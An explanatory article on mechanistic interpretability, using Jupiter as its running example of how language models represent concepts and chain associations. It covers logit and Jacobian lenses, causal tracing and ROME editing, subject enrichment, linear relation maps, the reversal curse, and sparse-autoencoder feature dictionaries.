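# Associative concept networks in language models, and how they chain one concept to the next

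## What happens inside a model between the question and the answer

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text by predicting the next piece of an enormous number of documents, and it picks up facts in the process. When asked "What is the largest planet in the solar system?", a current model answers "Jupiter". Before answering, the network may also compute related facts that don't appear in the answer, such as that Jupiter is a gas giant or that it has a famous storm and many moons. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, has methods for detecting such related concepts and testing what they do. These concepts can be drawn as a concept network, a graph with concepts as nodes and one kind of association between them as edges.

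A model's output alone reveals little about what happens between the question and the answer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for needlessly long answers, reproduces four chatbots' replies to almost the same question. GPT-3.5-Turbo replied only "Jupiter". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2 added facts such as diameters and comparisons of size or mass, and Gemini also classed Jupiter as a gas giant. The longer replies are weak evidence of the associations inside, because Gemini produced "gas giant" after it had already written "Jupiter", and GPT-3.5-Turbo may have had the same concept active without printing it. No published study appears to have traced this question through a model, so the planet chain illustrates how such processing could run, and the findings come from experiments on comparable prompts.

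### From words to scores

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. From there on, the network works only with these vectors, one per token position, as they pass through a stack of layers. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) examines a version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, that has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers and 48 layers.

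The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, as two additions:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream from the previous layer, and Attn and MLP are the current layer's two components. (The equations leave out some normalisation steps, which mostly rescale the vector.) Each component computes an update and adds it to the stream, so at any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus every update added so far. A later component can cancel an earlier one's update by adding its negative, but the stream is still a sum, so researchers can ask what one component contributed to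 an answer.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes three short vectors at every position, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mix of values to the stream at the querying position. Information therefore flows only forwards through the text. The position of "planet" can receive information from "largest", which precedes it, but not from "solar system", which follows. The model produces the answer at the last position, which begins as only a question mark or a marker that opens the reply, so any information about size and planets has to reach it through attention.

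The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately:

$$\Delta h = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Each row of $W_1$ tests the vector for some pattern. The function $\sigma$ determines how strongly the corresponding unit responds (a common choice sets all negative values to zero), and that unit adds the matching column of $W_2$ to the stream. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mainly routes and combines information, whereas MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts. It is therefore plausible that, for the planet question, attention gathers "largest", "planet" and "solar system" at one position, and MLP units that respond to the combination then add a representation of Jupiter.

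After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. If "Jupiter" has the highest probability, the model outputs it, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

### Concepts as directions

"Something that stands for Jupiter" needs a more exact meaning. The simplest candidate would be a single neuron that responds to Jupiter and to nothing else, and researchers did look for such neurons. Many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated concepts. The field has therefore shifted to features, directions in the space of activations (the vectors that the network computes) which need not line up with any one neuron. On this picture an activation is approximately a sum,

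$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is how much of it is present. The projection $\phi_i^\top h$ gives an approximate measure of that amount. The vector at the end of the planet question might then consist of a good deal of Jupiter, some planet, some astronomy, and a large remainder of grammar and formatting.

A space of 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, and a model trained on a large part of the internet surely has to distinguish more concepts than that. But the same space has room for vastly more directions that are nearly perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use these to encode many more features than they have dimensions. This causes crosstalk, meaning that a measurement along the Jupiter direction also picks up a little of every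 active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

The evidence is decent but falls short of proof. Sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary, have recovered millions of features from large models, and intervening on some of them changed the models' behavior. But Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can have several meanings even when features do not outnumber them, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. Some representations do not behave like single directions. A direction that works for a concept may also be only one of several ways the model represents it, so a search for the Jupiter feature could succeed and still miss some of the model's information about Jupiter.

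### The logit lens

If the residual stream keeps roughly the same coordinates from layer to layer, one can skip the remaining layers and apply the final step early. This is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist tried on GPT-2:

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

where norm is the model's usual final rescaling. The result is a ranked list of tokens for every layer, as if the computation had stopped there. In GPT-2 the lists tended to go from nonsense in the earliest layers to words of roughly the right kind and then to good guesses. In a passage that continued "an autoregressive", the intermediate guess after the fragment "aut" was "oreceptor", and only later layers arrived at "oregressive".

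It is a little surprising that the logit lens works, because a network could rotate its coordinates at every layer and still compute the same answers, while the lens would produce gibberish throughout. The explanation in *interpreting GPT* is that each layer only adds to its input, and that training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few drastic ones.

The lens can also show intermediate concepts before the answer appears. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, applies it to Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the lens finds only weak continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

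The logit lens is weakest in early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it fails to give plausible predictions for the open models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The paper also describes representational drift, in which different layers may represent the same feature differently, making the lens hard to interpret even when it works. The problem is milder in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues gave the model a question whose unstated middle step was Mars and whose answer was "red". The logit lens found Mars and then red in the upper layers, but below 58% of the model's depth it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The Jacobian lens, which corrects for the change of coordinates between layers, found "color" further down, then Mars,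 then red.

The lens can also list only single tokens, which matters especially for associations. "Gas giant" is two words, so it has no entry of its own, and a researcher who saw "gas" on the list would have to guess whether it referred to a type of planet or the fuel for a stove.

### What "associated" can mean

Suppose a researcher has good directions for Jupiter, Saturn, storm and gas giant, and reports that the model "associates" them. "Associates" can mean three different things.

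Two concepts can be associated in the sense that their directions are similar. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Jupiter and Saturn would probably have a high value, since so much that is true of one is true of the other. This similarity is part of the model's layout, so it holds whether or not the model is processing a prompt. Small values mean very little because superposition crowds many directions into the same space. Gurnee and colleagues note that a neuron's weights therefore inevitably overlap somewhat with directions that have no functional relation to the neuron. An overlap is evidence of a relation only if it clearly differs from what random directions would give.

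An association between two concepts can also mean that they are active together. Jupiter and storm might both be strongly active whenever the text is about the outer planets, even if their directions are almost perpendicular. A researcher has to run the model on many texts and count how often both concepts are active.

Association can also mean that one concept causes the other. For example, increasing Jupiter in a middle layer makes later layers add more Great Red Spot, and reducing it makes them add less. Influence goes from one concept to another, whereas the other two kinds of association are symmetric. A concept can also suppress another that it is associated with in those other ways. Jupiter and Saturn may have very similar directions but still compete as answers to the largest-planet question, so strengthening Saturn makes "Jupiter" less probable.

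The logit lens and related methods are readouts, which show what an activation encodes. A readout can support claims that two concepts are active together, but it cannot establish that one influenced the other. For example, a readout might show "gas giant" and "Jupiter" together just before the answer. The model may have first narrowed the field to gas giants and so arrived at Jupiter, or it may have arrived at Jupiter and activated "gas giant" as one of Jupiter's attributes. The words "largest planet" may also have activated both concepts separately, with neither affecting the other. All three processes can produce the same readout. Even the order in which the concepts appear does not show which process occurred, because an earlier concept may have no effect on a later one.

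What separates them is an intervention, a change to the activation while the model is running. Delete the gas giant direction and see whether "Jupiter" loses probability; then delete Jupiter and see whether gas giant fades in later layers. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score for such deletions,

$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{performance with the component removed}}{\text{performance of the intact model}}$$

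and recommend comparing it with the effect of removing random components of the same size. To put invented numbers on it: if the probability of "Jupiter" fell from 0.90 to 0.88 without gas giant, the score would be about 0.02, and gas giant would look like a bystander. The inference has a hole in it, though. Other parts of a network can compensate for a missing one, so a low score does not rule out that the concept normally contributes. A high score has its own weakness, because a crude deletion can damage features that merely overlap with the target.

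An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that a concept can be readable in a model's activations without affecting its output on a given task. They gave the model four kinds of task on eight short passages, each in a language that the text never named. The name of the language was readable in the activations at similar rates in all four tasks. They then replaced that representation with another language's, such as Spanish with French. When the task was to name the language, the answer changed to French, and when it was to name a famous author in that language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The other two tasks did not depend on the representation. The model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence in the middle of the text.

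### One hop and two

The largest-planet question takes one hop, a single step of factual recall from a description to the thing described, so it is a poor test of whether one concept leads to another. Finding Jupiter in the later layers would be unsurprising, because "Jupiter" is the word the model is about to output.

The answer to the prompt "The best-known storm on the largest planet is called" is the Great Red Spot, and neither the prompt nor the answer mentions Jupiter. The obvious route to the answer takes two hops, from the largest planet to Jupiter and from Jupiter to its storm. Jupiter is the bridge entity, the unstated concept that links the two hops. But texts about planets and storms mention the Great Red Spot so often that a model could also go straight from "storm" and "planet" to the answer. Researchers call this a shortcut. Both routes give the same answer, so the output alone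 doesn't show which one the model used.

Finding Jupiter in the middle layers would be encouraging but, for the reasons above, inconclusive. The better test is to swap the model's representation of Jupiter for that of Neptune during processing and see whether the answer changes to the Great Dark Spot, Neptune's best-known storm. Gurnee and colleagues ran a test like this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. When they swapped the representation of spider for that of ant, it answered 6. If the model had used a shortcut from "spins webs" to "8", the swap would not have changed its answer. A change to "Great Dark Spot" would similarly be evidence that the model uses Jupiter to reach its answer. If it still answered "Great Red Spot", the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have used a shortcut or the swap might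 have missed part of how it represents Jupiter.

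## How the name of a thing calls up its attributes

The prompt "Jupiter is a" is easier to study than the largest-planet question because it names Jupiter. Most research on factual recall uses prompts like this, which contain a subject (Jupiter) and express a relation (what kind of thing the subject is). The model has to supply the attribute, such as "planet" or "gas giant".

On the standard account, the model recalls an attribute of a named subject in three steps. At the last token of the subject's name, MLPs in the early and middle layers add many of the subject's attributes to the residual stream (subject enrichment). Attention carries information about the relation to the last position in the prompt. Attention heads in the upper layers then read the enriched subject, extract the attribute that fits the relation, and add it at the last position, where the model produces its answer. The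 experiments behind this account date from 2022 and 2023 and mostly used GPT-2 and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. Later work on other models has confirmed some parts of the account and corrected others.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". They then ran the same prompt with random noise added to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which made "Seattle" less likely. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one vector, at one position and one layer, to its value from the clean run. If the answer recovers, that vector carried something the answer depends on. The size of the recovery is the vector's indirect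 effect,

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

where $o$ is the correct answer.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP output at that token, they recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 when they restored only the attention output. They also repeated the test while holding the MLPs at their corrupted values, and restoring vectors in the lowest layers no longer had an effect. Holding attention at its corrupted values made no similar difference.

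Their explanation was that middle-layer MLPs work as a memory. The vector that encodes the subject acts as a key, and the MLP's output is the value stored under it, which contains facts about the subject. If that is right, changing one stored value should change one fact. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), does this by altering the output matrix $W_2$ of a single MLP:

$$\hat W_2 = W_2 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

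Here $k_*$ is the subject's key, and $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which helps limit the damage to other facts. $\Lambda$ is a vector chosen so that $\hat W_2 k_* = v_*$, where $v_*$ is a value that makes the model give the new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. On a test set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. The rate was 99.6% with ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the new fact), so the 99.8% is not strong evidence by itself. Meng and colleagues' main evidence is that ROME's edits also carry over to rephrased prompts without disturbing other facts.

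A successful edit still doesn't prove that the fact was stored in the edited place. Hase and others found that editing weights elsewhere can also change a fact. This finding led Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, to study how a model retrieves a fact while it processes a prompt.

### Enrichment and extraction

Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". To find out at which layers information reaches the prompt's last position, they stopped that position from attending to chosen earlier tokens in a window of neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining tokens, which express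 the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45% in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject.

They then applied the logit lens to the last token of the name to see what the subject's vector contains by that point. They took the 50 highest-ranked tokens, left out common words, and measured the share that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share, called the attributes rate, rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of a name's token vectors entering the first layer scored only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". For "Chromecast", those at layer 22 of GPT-J included "HDMI", "USB" and "Google".

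The attributes rate is a loose measure because it counts any uncommon word that appears around the subject in Wikipedia, whether or not the word corresponds to a fact about the subject. The list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, contained "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The model seems to add a mixture of facts and looser associations to a name.

Geva and colleagues looked for the source of the enrichment by setting the updates at the last subject token to zero for ten layers in a row. Zeroing the early MLP updates cut GPT-2's attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while zeroing the attention updates cut it by less than 30%. This places the enrichment somewhat earlier in the network than the middle-layer MLPs that Meng and colleagues had emphasised.

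For the extraction step, Geva and colleagues checked whether any single attention update to the last position had the model's final answer as its top-ranked token. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates. The heads do more than pass along the subject's most prominent attribute, since the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector before attention brought it to the top. Extraction also depends on enrichment. The extraction rate fell by up to 50% when the researchers gave the attention layers early, unenriched versions of the subject's vectors.

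Attention heads also seem to store some facts themselves, as well as moving facts stored in the MLPs. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head's own weights linked a token of the subject's name to the right attribute.

This also differs between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran versions of these tests on 17 models. In the GPT and LLaMA families, early MLPs at the last subject token again had the largest effects. In models based on Qwen, a family from Alibaba, early attention layers contributed more. Severing those layers hardly changed the result, which Choe and colleagues attributed to the test not suppressing attention thoroughly enough. Setting the attention outputs to zero did reveal the contribution. It's less clear that Qwen stores its facts in those layers. MLPs work on one position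 at a time, so early attention has to combine the several tokens of a name, and disabling it could harm recall simply because later layers no longer receive the whole name.

### Why attributes come up that nobody asked for

When a prompt asks who owns Chromecast, the model adds attributes such as "HDMI" even though the answer doesn't require them. A simple explanation is that the model can't attend to later words when it processes a name. In "Jupiter is a", the computation at "Jupiter" must be the same whether the text continues with "is a", "'s largest moon is" or "is best known for its". Adding many attributes at the name prepares the model for more of these continuations, so training favors this.

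Even when a prompt puts the relation before the subject, as in "The best-known storm on Jupiter is", the model doesn't seem to look up only the attributes that the relation calls for. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies as finding that the lookup depends largely on the subject's name and much less on the preceding context.

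This is the most direct way for "Jupiter" to bring up "gas giant" and "Great Red Spot" in a prompt about something else. The name activates both, but none of the experiments on enrichment tests whether "gas giant", once active, helps to activate "Great Red Spot".

Rohweder and colleagues built the entity lens, a variant of the Jacobian lens, to read out what a model associates with a name before the prompt specifies an attribute. The lens places the name in the neutral prompt "... is known for" and uses other entities of the same type to estimate which words the name's vector makes more likely. One version subtracts what the entities have in common. For "Russia", this is meant to bring out associations such as "vodka" and "Kremlin" that Spain and Italy do not share.

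The lens also showed that names sometimes evoked the wrong thing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five words on OLMo-3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the lens gave "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC is also an abbreviation for computer-controlled machine tools. Jupiter is both a Roman god and a planet, so without earlier context, "Jupiter is a" could plausibly activate mythology as well as astronomy.

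### One linear map for each relation

Once the subject's vector holds many attributes, the model still has to get from that vector to the one it needs. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that a simple formula often approximates this step:

$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W_r s + b_r$$

The input $s$ is the subject's vector in an intermediate layer, and the output approximates the final-layer vector that determines the model's answer. Each relation $r$ has its own matrix $W_r$ and offset $b_r$. The matrix is an average Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final vector changes when each number in $s$ changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues computed it from eight examples per relation and added the factor $\beta$ because the Jacobian tends to underestimate the change. One such map might take planets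 to their types, and another might take them to their largest moons.

They tested 47 relations, mainly on GPT-J. For 48% of them, the map reproduced the model's answer for most subjects. It did much worse when they applied it to the name's vector before the first layer, which again suggests that the layers in between add the attributes. They found no good map for some relations. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method they tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time.

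A map that predicts the answer could still differ from what the network does, so they also ran the maps backwards. For example, the model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", and the reversed map gives a change to the vector for Miles Davis that should turn the answer into "guitar". These edits tended to succeed more often for relations with more accurate maps, with a correlation of 0.84 between the two under the settings that worked best for editing.

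The maps can also extract several attributes from the same name. On the prompt "Bill Bradley was a", one map extracted the sport played by Bradley, a former senator and basketball player, and another extracted his university, though the prompt mentions neither. The method could find the correct attribute even when misleading context kept GPT-J from giving it.

The maps work for some relations and fail for others. In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found that a map from countries to their capitals matched the model 87.5% of the time, while one from people to their fathers matched it only 7.5% of the time. They compared such scores for 28 relations with how highly the entity lens ranked the model's answers. The two correlated at 0.74, even though the lens had no information about the relation. Across seven models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.74. They interpret this to mean that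 a linear map works to the extent that the subject already evokes the answer. If so, a map for Jupiter's storm should work better than one for an obscure measurement of its atmosphere.

The evidence is correlational, and the explanation doesn't cover every case. A map can do well because there are very few possible answers, as with the gender of a first name, even if the name doesn't strongly evoke any of them. A higher attributes rate also did not predict a more accurate map, since the correlation between the two ranged from roughly zero to −0.55, depending on the model. A subject's vector can therefore encode many related words without making a particular attribute easy to extract.

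Scoring only the first token of an answer can also count wrong answers as correct. When asked which university each of 91 people attended, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of them, and the standard test counts that as correct for any university whose name starts that way. "Great Red Spot" would have the same problem, since many names begin with "Great".

### How training builds the links

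Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied how models learn to link names to attributes. They trained small transformers (8 layers, 44 million parameters) on artificial biographies. Each invented person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. Each test biography used sentence patterns the model had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by memorising sentences.

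Learning went through three phases. The models first quickly learned which attribute values were common overall, such as which cities appeared often as birthplaces. They then stopped improving for a long time, with predictions about as good as possible without information about any individual. They started to link particular people to particular attributes only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

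Zucchet and colleagues traced the plateau to attention. When a model predicts the wrong birthplace, training has to adjust the computation at the person's name, and the error signal reaches that position through attention. Until attention from the answer's position focuses on the name, much of the signal goes to irrelevant words. To test this, they trained a new model from scratch with the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared.

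It also became shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, because a model can learn the necessary attention patterns from the frequent cases and reuse them for the rest. Real text is very uneven in this way, and Jupiter is surely one of its more frequent subjects. Frequency also seems to affect the form of the link. Rohweder and colleagues cite Merullo and others, who found that linear maps are more accurate when subject and attribute often appear together in the training data.

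The models began to make confident false predictions about unfamiliar people just as they began to learn facts about familiar ones. Fine-tuning them on new people quickly damaged what they had already learned. Their attention patterns hardly changed as this happened, which suggests that new entries overwrote old ones in the MLPs. These results come from small models and artificial text, but they fit the view of MLPs as key-value memory.

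### From a description to a name

In these biographies, the name always came before the attribute. The prompt "The largest planet is" reverses that order: it gives the description, and the model has to produce the name. If the model stored facts as a symmetrical network, where a link from Jupiter to "largest planet" also worked in reverse, the order would not matter.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that a model's recall of a fact depends heavily on whether the name or the description came first in training. They invented celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about them, with 30 paraphrases for each fact. Some facts had the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of ...") and others had the description first. When the test question followed the order of the training sentences, the largest model gave the right description 50.0% of the time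 and the right name 96.7% of the time. When the question reversed the order, accuracy was 0.0% for names and 0.1% for descriptions. The model didn't give the correct name a higher probability than a random name from the training set. Larger models, more data and different training settings made no difference.

They found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases but, given the parent, could name the celebrity in only 33%. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data. Both gaps concern facts that a model has to recall from its weights. If the prompt states that A is B, models can work out that B is A.

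The training objective accounts for much of this asymmetry. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that learning to continue "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B from A, but not A from B. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested whether the failure comes from word order or from models not understanding inverse relations. Word order was responsible, and models that had seen facts in both orders answered in both directions about equally well. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) proposes a deeper cause. It suggests that a model represents the same concept differently when reading it as a subject than when predicting it as an answer. If so, "Jupiter" in a prompt and "Jupiter" as an answer may be less closely connected than they look.

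Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens because word frequencies are so uneven that many facts remain rare. They improved reverse recall by also training on reversed text that kept names intact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports success with a different addition to the training data.

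Even a model that can answer in both directions may have learned two separate links. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. On Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, this raised reverse accuracy from near zero to 86.4% for a BERT model and 45.0% for a version of Gemma 3. But if training never required the model to predict the name, reverse accuracy dropped to 0%. The representation of a fact was about as far from its reverse as from other facts, and a simple classifier could not find a consistent step from a fact to its reverse, though a more complicated connection remains possible.

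The most recent large comparison suggests that newer models still do worse on reverse questions, although they do not fail completely. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could complete 95% to 98% of the facts in their original context, but without first writing out their reasoning, they failed to recall 25% to 33% of them reliably across differently worded direct and reverse questions. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but often cannot access it. However, the multiple-choice options put the missing name into the prompt, so a model could also have answered by starting from each name and checking whether the description follows, using only the forward link.

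The reversal curse is unlikely to cause trouble for Jupiter, because "Jupiter is the largest planet" and "the largest planet, Jupiter" are both common in ordinary text, so the model has probably learned each direction separately. In the second phrase, "largest planet" can be the subject and "Jupiter" the attribute, so the MLPs at "planet" might add Jupiter just as they would add "gas giant" to a name.

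Jupiter's own attributes are then harder to explain. In the experiments on enrichment, the name was in the prompt, so the early MLPs could enrich it from the first layer. In "The largest planet is", Jupiter becomes available only after some layers have computed it, which leaves fewer layers to add attributes such as its storm or its moons. Once the model has output "Jupiter", the name is part of the text and enrichment can start at the first layer. That could be how Gemini came to mention "gas giant" after giving its answer.

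## Building a map of linked concepts from a model's features

To draw a concept network around Jupiter, a researcher first needs a list of the concepts the model represents. A sparse autoencoder produces one without anyone choosing the concepts in advance. The logit lens can't, because it only ranks single tokens, and the experiments on subject enrichment start from names that the researchers picked. Each feature in the autoencoder's dictionary becomes a node, and the edges can stand for any of the three kinds of association: similar directions, activity at the same time, or influence of one feature on another.

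### Finding the nodes

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on activations recorded from a language model, whose own weights stay fixed. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized model. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top x + b_i)$$

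Here $x$ is the model's activation, $w_i$ is the pattern that feature $i$ responds to, $b_i$ is an offset, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the active features,

$$\hat x = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $b^{\mathrm{dec}}$ is another learned offset. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the average of

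$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which is large when the rebuilt activation differs from the original. The second is a sparsity penalty. Every active feature adds to it, so the autoencoder learns to describe each activation with few features. $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to reconstruction accuracy. Some autoencoders drop the penalty and instead keep only the $k$ most active features.

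Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so any map built on these features may miss up to about a third of that variance. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

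GPT-2 Small, the smallest GPT-2 model, is easier to explore because its feature dictionaries are public. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) uses one with 24,576 features for activations of 768 numbers. Neuronpedia, a website where researchers publish and inspect features, lists the words whose scores each feature's direction raises most. One planet feature at layer 3 promotes "orbiting" (1.10), followed by words including Ceres (1.02), Venus (0.95), Neptune (0.93), Pluto (0.91) and Jupiter (0.88). It is active on 0.009% of tokens, about one in 11,000. A map with this feature as a node would have one point for planets in general, with no separate point for Jupiter.

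The words that a feature promotes differ by layer. At layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia has a feature that mostly promotes forms of the word "planet". At layer 1, it has a feature whose top word is Jupiter, at 1.31, ahead of Neptune, Pluto, Venus and Saturn. Like the logit lens, these word lists compare a direction with the output vocabulary and skip the layers in between. They are good evidence that planet names lie close together in the model, but weaker evidence of how the features affect its output.

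Features don't come with names, so language models label each one after reading examples of text that activates it. These labels can be wrong. For a layer 8 feature on Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote that it covers space exploration and astronomical activities, while GPT-4o mini wrote that it covers mentions of "plan". The feature promotes word endings such as "etary", "ning", "ner" and "ets", which turn "plan" into "planetary", "planning", "planner" and "planets", so the second label is clearly better. A researcher who searched the first set of labels for astronomy would have wrongly placed this feature next to Jupiter on the map. Another feature, at layer 3, has a label about planetary science, but according to Neuronpedia it promotes "colonization", "abduction" and "warfare" as well as "planetary", which sounds more like science fiction.

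### Edges from similar directions

The simplest edge compares the directions of two features:

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i^\top d_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}$$

Templeton and colleagues mapped feature neighbourhoods this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model now several generations old. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco, were close to a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist attractions abroad, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. Around an immunology feature, they found clusters for diseases and for vaccines and other techniques. Features for immunity in the legal and social sense formed a cluster well apart from these.

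This kind of map doesn't show how concepts are related. In the last cluster, vaccines are related to immunology by subject, whereas legal immunity mainly shares a word with it, and the cosine doesn't distinguish the two relationships. Similarly, a neighbourhood of Jupiter could contain Saturn, a storm and a Roman god, each related to the planet in a different way.

The nodes also depend on the size of the dictionary. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one San Francisco feature, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones, a pattern called feature splitting. The larger dictionaries also had earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the smallest. Even the largest had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list all of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. Templeton and colleagues estimated that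 a dictionary would need roughly a billion active features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The lack of a Great Red Spot node would therefore be poor evidence that the model doesn't know about the storm, since several broader features together can also represent it.

Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, gives two reasons to doubt that splitting stops once a dictionary reaches the model's basic concepts. When features from a larger dictionary were inserted into a smaller one, some carried information the smaller one lacked, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. A second autoencoder, trained on the feature directions of the first, often broke those features down into combinations of others, so the larger dictionary's features were not basic units. Leask recommends choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

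GPT-2 Small has public dictionaries of several sizes for the same layer. In a layer 8 dictionary with 12,288 features, Neuronpedia shows a feature for mentions of planets, which promotes Ceres, Venus and Earth. In the dictionary with 24,576 features, Neuronpedia labels one feature as being about Jupiter, its moons and Pluto, but this label is probably too narrow. The words the feature promotes are mostly forms of "orbit", and it is active on 0.060% of tokens, almost as often as the planet feature (0.070%). If the label is too narrow, the feature isn't a Jupiter node, and it isn't evidence that the planet feature split into narrower ones in the larger dictionary.

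Feature absorption is a more troublesome effect, in which a general feature stops responding to some of its cases because a more specific feature responds to them instead. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a feature for female names such as "Mary", "Lily" and "Jane". If "Lily" gets its own feature, the general feature may stop responding to that name. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that when one concept contains another, absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without worsening the reconstruction.

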